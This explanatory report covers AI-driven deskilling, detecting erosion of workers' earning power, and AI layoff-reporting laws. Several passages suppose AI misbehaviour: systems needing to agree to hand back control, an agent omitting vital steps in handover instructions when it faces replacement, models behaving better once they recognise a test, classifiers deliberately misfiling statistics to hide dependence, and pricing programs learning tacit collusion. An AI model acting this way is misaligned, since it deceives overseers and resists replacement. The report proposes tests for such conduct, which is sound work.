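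The best-known test of this kind involves colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres began using the software in late 2021 and some after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

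The data cover only September 2021 to March 2022 and include no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so other changes at those centres during the winter could have contributed to the fall. Sánchez considers the finding an early signal that needs further testing.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

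| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, later | When the later test took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they still used AI for other patients |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After they had stopped using AI |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After they had stopped using AI |

The timing may explain the different results. A doctor who has the software only on some days may come to rely on it and pay less attention on the days without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. If this kind of inattention caused the Polish decline, the decline might disappear once doctors have worked without the software for a while. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary.

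The Norwegian results are only partly reassuring. The software did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. It helped the inexperienced doctors, who found polyps in 39.5 percent of colonoscopies while using it, but they were still learning, and improvement with practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between patients, the results do not rule out a modest decline in either group.

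A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over such a long period.

So far, the evidence that people pay less attention while AI is helping them is stronger than the evidence that they permanently lose the skill. All three studies concern software that points something out while the doctor still performs the procedure. They cannot show how quickly skills would fade if an agent did the whole task and left its user with no practice.

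### Taking a function back

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover control from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to give it up, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many organisations at once would be costly and complicated. He and Moon recommend that organisations assess in advance whether they could restore human decision-making.

One way to measure dependence on AI is to count how many people a function would need to run without it and estimate how long training them would take. Suppose a tax office needs 60 assessors to work without AI, has 12 left and can train 10 a year. It would need almost five years to replace the rest, even if nobody left in the meantime. If it had kept 40 assessors doing the work, it would need two years. The office could then weigh the cost of employing 28 more assessors against the disadvantage of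 being unable to refuse its AI supplier's terms for almost three more years.

An office could pass this test and still be losing shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of a person's own situation. People who work a problem out for themselves also add to the general knowledge. If AI gives them accurate answers for their own situation, they have less reason to make the effort, and the general knowledge shrinks.

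According to the Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but when AI agents are very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model can also have a tipping point, after which the community no longer learns enough to sustain what it knows. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that any profession is near such a point. But it means that testing current staff is not enough, because they may be relying on knowledge that nobody is renewing.

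People have recovered some skills that machines had made unnecessary. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem pointless. It brought the lessons back in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Officers on merchant ships had kept learning the method, so plenty of people could still teach it.

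## Could monitoring detect the erosion in time and show whether it is deliberate?

Monitoring could detect a slow loss of earning power, but yearly figures might take five years or more to show it, and a fast loss could do most of its damage before then. Employment and income figures also can't show whether anyone intends the loss. To establish intent, investigators would need to know what a company or an AI system gave up to worsen other people's alternatives. American states have begun collecting data on AI and layoffs, although AI seems so far to have affected hiring more than layoffs.

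### How long a trend takes to show

Suppose workers' share of a country's income is falling by 0.3 percentage points a year. Booms, recessions and sampling errors also push each year's figure up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. These numbers are invented, but the US labour share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000. A statistician who fits a straight line through *n* yearly readings can estimate the trend with a standard error of

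0.5 / √(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12)

A common rule is to take a trend seriously once the estimate is at least twice its standard error.

| Yearly readings | Standard error | True trend ÷ standard error | Chance that the estimate passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 69% |
| 7 | 0.09 | 3.2 | 88% |

The trend reaches twice its standard error only at the sixth reading, five years after the first, when the share has already fallen by 1.5 points. Even then, random noise has a 31 percent chance of hiding it. If the statistician also has to estimate the size of the noise from those six readings, the usual threshold rises to about 2.8 standard errors, and detection is likely to take another year.

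A fall of one point a year would pass the test at the third reading but would leave less time to respond. Some figures, such as wages, may give no warning until it is too late. In Korinek and Suh's scenario where machines take over all tasks within five years, wages hold up for about three years and then collapse.

Payroll companies and AI developers could supply monthly figures. If each were as precise as a yearly figure and its error were independent of the previous month's, the trend would pass the test at the 27th reading, a little over two years after the first. But errors tend to persist. For example, a payroll company that wins a few unusual clients in March will still have them in April. If nine-tenths of each month's error carries over into the next, the trend needs 60 readings, or almost five years, to pass the test, which is hardly sooner than with yearly figures.

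Errors that grow steadily are worse, because they look like a trend. If a payroll company's clients gradually come to include more firms that hire few beginners, its data will show a decline in the hiring of beginners, however often it publishes them. A second source with different errors would help more than publishing more often. The government's survey, for example, showed a much smaller gap in young people's employment than ADP's payroll data did. Monthly data are more useful for dating a sudden change, such as a halt in hiring just after a new AI model comes out.

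### Looking for a sacrifice

A fall of 0.3 points a year looks the same whether companies are competing honestly or trying to make people desperate for work. The test below, inferred from the bargaining formula, may distinguish the two. It is not an established method, and nobody has tried it on AI companies.

The stronger party gets (*S* + *s* − *w*)/2, where *S* is what the two sides can produce together and *s* and *w* are the stronger and weaker sides' outside options. If the stronger party does something that costs it *c*, its income changes by

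[(Δ*S* + Δ*s*)/2 − *c*] − Δ*w*/2

where Δ means "change in". The part in square brackets is what the stronger party would have gained if the weaker one's alternatives had stayed the same. If that part is zero or negative but the total is positive, the action pays only because it leaves the weaker party with worse alternatives. The planter who evicted the farmer lost 5 because the harvest shrank, and gained 15 because the farmer had less to fall back on. For a mill owner who undersells weavers, the part in brackets is positive, because it includes the profit on the cloth.

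Investigators should therefore look for a party that gives up its own gains to worsen others' alternatives. Competition lawyers use a similar idea. In 1981 the economists Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed treating conduct as predatory if it sacrifices profit and makes sense only because it drives a rival out. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado. The company had refused to sell lift tickets to the owner of the fourth, even at full price, and had no convincing business reason for turning down the sales.

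| Conduct | What would suggest deliberate erosion | Innocent explanation | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company sells below cost, then raises its price | It expected to recover its losses only once customers had no alternative | It was attracting its first customers while costs fell | Its forecasts from the time, and whether prices rise most where alternatives have gone |
| A supplier stops customers from moving their records to a rival | It spends money on the barrier and loses sales because of it | Transfers could leak private data | Whether it also refuses secure transfers |
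| A company lobbies for a ban on an alternative to its product | It opposes milder rules that would remove the danger equally well | The alternative is dangerous | Its private and public responses to milder rules |
| Many AI systems discourage people from learning the work | They do their assigned tasks worse in order to do so | They had the same training and picked up the same habit | Experiments that change whether people could replace them |

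Selling below cost is common among young technology companies, so on its own it is weak evidence that the erosion is deliberate. Suppose an AI bookkeeping service costs 10 dollars a month per customer to run, sells for 6 dollars and has a million customers. It loses 96 million dollars in two years. If better chips then reduce its costs to 3 dollars, it can keep charging 6 and recover the loss in under three years, even if all its rivals stay in business. If its costs stay at 10 dollars, it has to charge more than 10 to recover the loss, which customers are more likely to accept if they have already dismissed their bookkeepers.

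The test of lobbying could also have applied to Kenya's settlers. If they had wanted the ban on African coffee growing only because of plant disease, inspections should have satisfied them.

Even when a company clearly gives up sales, it may have an innocent reason. Anthropic gave up sales when it cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said that Anthropic was short of computing power and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. If other customers were waiting for the same computing power, Anthropic lost little by cutting Windsurf off. Only its internal records could show how much it expected to lose.

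Researchers can run experiments on AI systems that they can't run on companies. They could ask an AI agent to write instructions for its job, telling it in half the trials that the reader will replace it and in the other half that the reader only wants to understand the work. If it left out a vital step in 30 percent of the trials where it faced replacement and in 5 percent of the others, carelessness would not explain the difference. But models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one.

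Similar behavior among many AI systems does not show that they have agreed on a plan. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any program that undercut the others. This would hurt people just as a conspiracy would, but the remedy would be to change how companies train or use the programs.

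The test also misses deliberate harm that is profitable. A mill owner might want weavers to be desperate for work and still make money from every yard of cloth, so a company that makes no sacrifice may still be guilty. If deliberate erosion is rare, the test would also flag many innocent companies. Suppose 20 companies out of 1,000 are guilty, and the test catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 16 guilty companies and 98 innocent ones. A flag would therefore justify demanding internal documents, but not imposing a fine.

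### What employers have to report

Employers seem to give different answers about AI and layoffs depending on who asks. The Newsweek article *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the United States in the first eleven months of 2026, which was 21 percent of all cuts and more than double the 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

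New York's official layoff notices give the opposite impression. In March 2025 the state added a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to a mass layoff. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the following year or so blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

Both sets of figures could be misleading. Executives may prefer to tell investors that layoffs are due to AI rather than weak sales, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support employers' claims. In New York, employers may not know whether they have to tick the box, because the state never amended the law that requires the notices. The form is also unclear about whether AI must be the only reason for the layoffs or just one of them.

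Other states are starting to ask similar questions. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI. California's governor signed a broader law, SB 951, on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2027. Employers will have to name the job functions they are automating, according to a bill summary published by CalMatters, and the state will publish totals every quarter. The employment law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law does not change the existing penalties or the rules on which employers must give notice.

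Layoff notices also don't record when firms hire fewer beginners, which is the erosion that the best current data suggest. An earlier version of SB 951 would have made employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The signed law covers mass layoffs, relocations and terminations, and requires a single report on how AI affects hiring by the beginning of 2028.

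The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would cover some unfilled jobs. Every quarter, listed companies and federal agencies would have to report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained "substantially due to" AI. They would also have to report posts they had decided not to refill. The Labor Department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end. But a post counts as unfilled only if someone held it in the previous quarter. If a firm with 100 accountants would have hired 20 more without AI, it would not have to report those 20 jobs.

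The bill sets no penalty for failing to report and lets the Labor Department decide which private companies to include. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026, but Congress had not passed it by early December. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A firm that buys AI, loses a large client and moves an office in the same year may not know which of these caused a particular layoff.

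New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to file yearly reports that include jobs and hours lost to AI and posts they chose not to refill. On 27 August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A separate New York proposal would make employers name the company that supplied the AI. That could show whether job losses at hundreds of firms trace back to a single supplier, which none of the totals above would reveal.

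### Usage data, surveys and practice without AI

AI developers know sooner than anyone else what people are using AI to do. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in April and sent to committee, would create a public database of these uses by task, region and age group. Companies would share data voluntarily, and the government could not treat a company worse for refusing. OpenAI has praised the bill's approach, according to one of its two sponsors (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

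This database would help somewhat to detect erosion but would do almost nothing to establish intent. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, and the government could not say which developer had supplied any of it. Developers would also have to leave out anything their contracts with business customers keep confidential. Companies replacing staff with AI are likely to have such contracts, so the database could show much more about students' essays than about automated call centres.

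Official surveys are slower, but they can include people and firms that use no AI. The Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI since 2023. In March 2026, senators pressed the bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add more questions, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill that had a Senate hearing in July, would require such questions and track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. At that hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center think tank recommended linking firms' answers to their hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She also wanted employers to include each worker's occupation in the wage records they already file. Together, these changes would show directly whether firms that adopt AI stop hiring junior accountants, without asking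 employers to explain why.

Few organisations have to test whether they could work without AI. The closest rule is an EU law that has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave suppliers of critical technology services and to test those plans. A bank can comply by moving to another AI supplier, so complying does not show whether its own staff could still do the work. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could measure human participation in decisions as part of assessing AI risk.

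### Figures that someone wants to change

Most of these figures come from people with an interest in the result. An employer can blame AI or avoid mentioning it, and a developer can choose what to share. Governments have interests too. Iraq's government probably did when it manipulated its child mortality figures in 1999. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and accused the bureau, without evidence, of rigging its numbers.

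Figures are easier to trust if they come from people who would gain by lying in opposite directions. An employer can reduce its payroll tax by understating wages, while a worker applying for unemployment benefits may gain by overstating them, so if their records match, both are probably honest. New York could similarly compare each company's layoff notice with what the company told its shareholders about the same layoffs.

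AI systems increasingly help produce the statistics as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used machine learning since 2014 to categorize descriptions of workplace injuries, and Anthropic uses Claude to classify people's conversations with Claude for its Economic Index. Suppose software that sorts job descriptions into occupations correctly identifies 200 programmers, but after an update it files 10 of them under management. The statistics would then show 5 percent fewer programmers, although nobody had changed jobs.

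An AI system that wanted to hide people's growing dependence on it could make errors like this deliberately. None is known to have done so, but the same checks would catch many errors, whether accidental or deliberate. Statisticians can run the old and new versions on the same records before switching, and have people recheck a random sample. If 1 percent of the records are wrong, someone who rechecks 500 random records has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one error. This works only if the checkers can still classify records themselves and don't simply accept the software's answer.

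Another problem with surveys is that AI can answer them. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8 percent of the checks that online surveys use to catch bots and careless respondents. Official surveys that contact a random sample of addresses are much harder to flood with fake answers than online polls that anyone can join, but they cost more.

### When to act on a warning

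How certain a government should be before it acts depends on what it plans to do. If acting on a false alarm would cost *C*, and acting on a true one would bring a net benefit of *B*, it is worth acting when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose a tax office could keep 28 more human assessors for 3 million dollars. If its AI supplier later tried to exploit its dependence, they would save the office 27 million after their cost. The office should keep them if it thinks the chance of this is above 10 percent. Now suppose a ban on AI in tax offices would waste 300 million if the fear were unfounded and bring a net benefit of 200 million if it were justified. The ban would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 60 percent. Waiting for a sixth yearly reading therefore makes little sense before keeping a few assessors, but quite a lot before banning the software.

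Some responses could start automatically. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed letting people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as now, whenever unemployment rises sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. A trigger like this saves months of debate, but the unemployment rate can leave out much of the erosion, such as graduates settling for jobs in shops.

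Good triggers can also go off by mistake. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a point above its low of the previous year. The rule had matched every American recession since 1970. It went off in the summer of 2024 and no recession followed, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. False alarms become more common as governments watch more figures. If each of 20 unrelated figures has a 2.3 percent chance of appearing to worsen significantly by luck, there is a 37 percent chance that at least one will.

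Extra unemployment benefits prompted by a false alarm cost money, but they still help the people who receive them. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Training is riskier because it may prepare people for jobs that don't appear. Restrictions on AI could do the most harm if the alarm were false, since they could deprive patients and small businesses of useful tools. They could also protect the largest AI companies from new competitors, leaving everyone more dependent on those companies.

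Penalties can also make employers' reports less reliable. The New York proposal that would make employers name their AI supplier would also require them to give workers displaced by AI 90 days of continued employment or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining programme. An employer might avoid these costs by blaming job cuts on the economy instead of AI. Deliberate evasion could bring fines of up to 10,000 dollars a day, but the state would first have to prove that AI caused the job losses. Employers would be more likely to report honestly if the state required the same help for workers who lost their jobs for any reason, and used the information about AI only for statistics.
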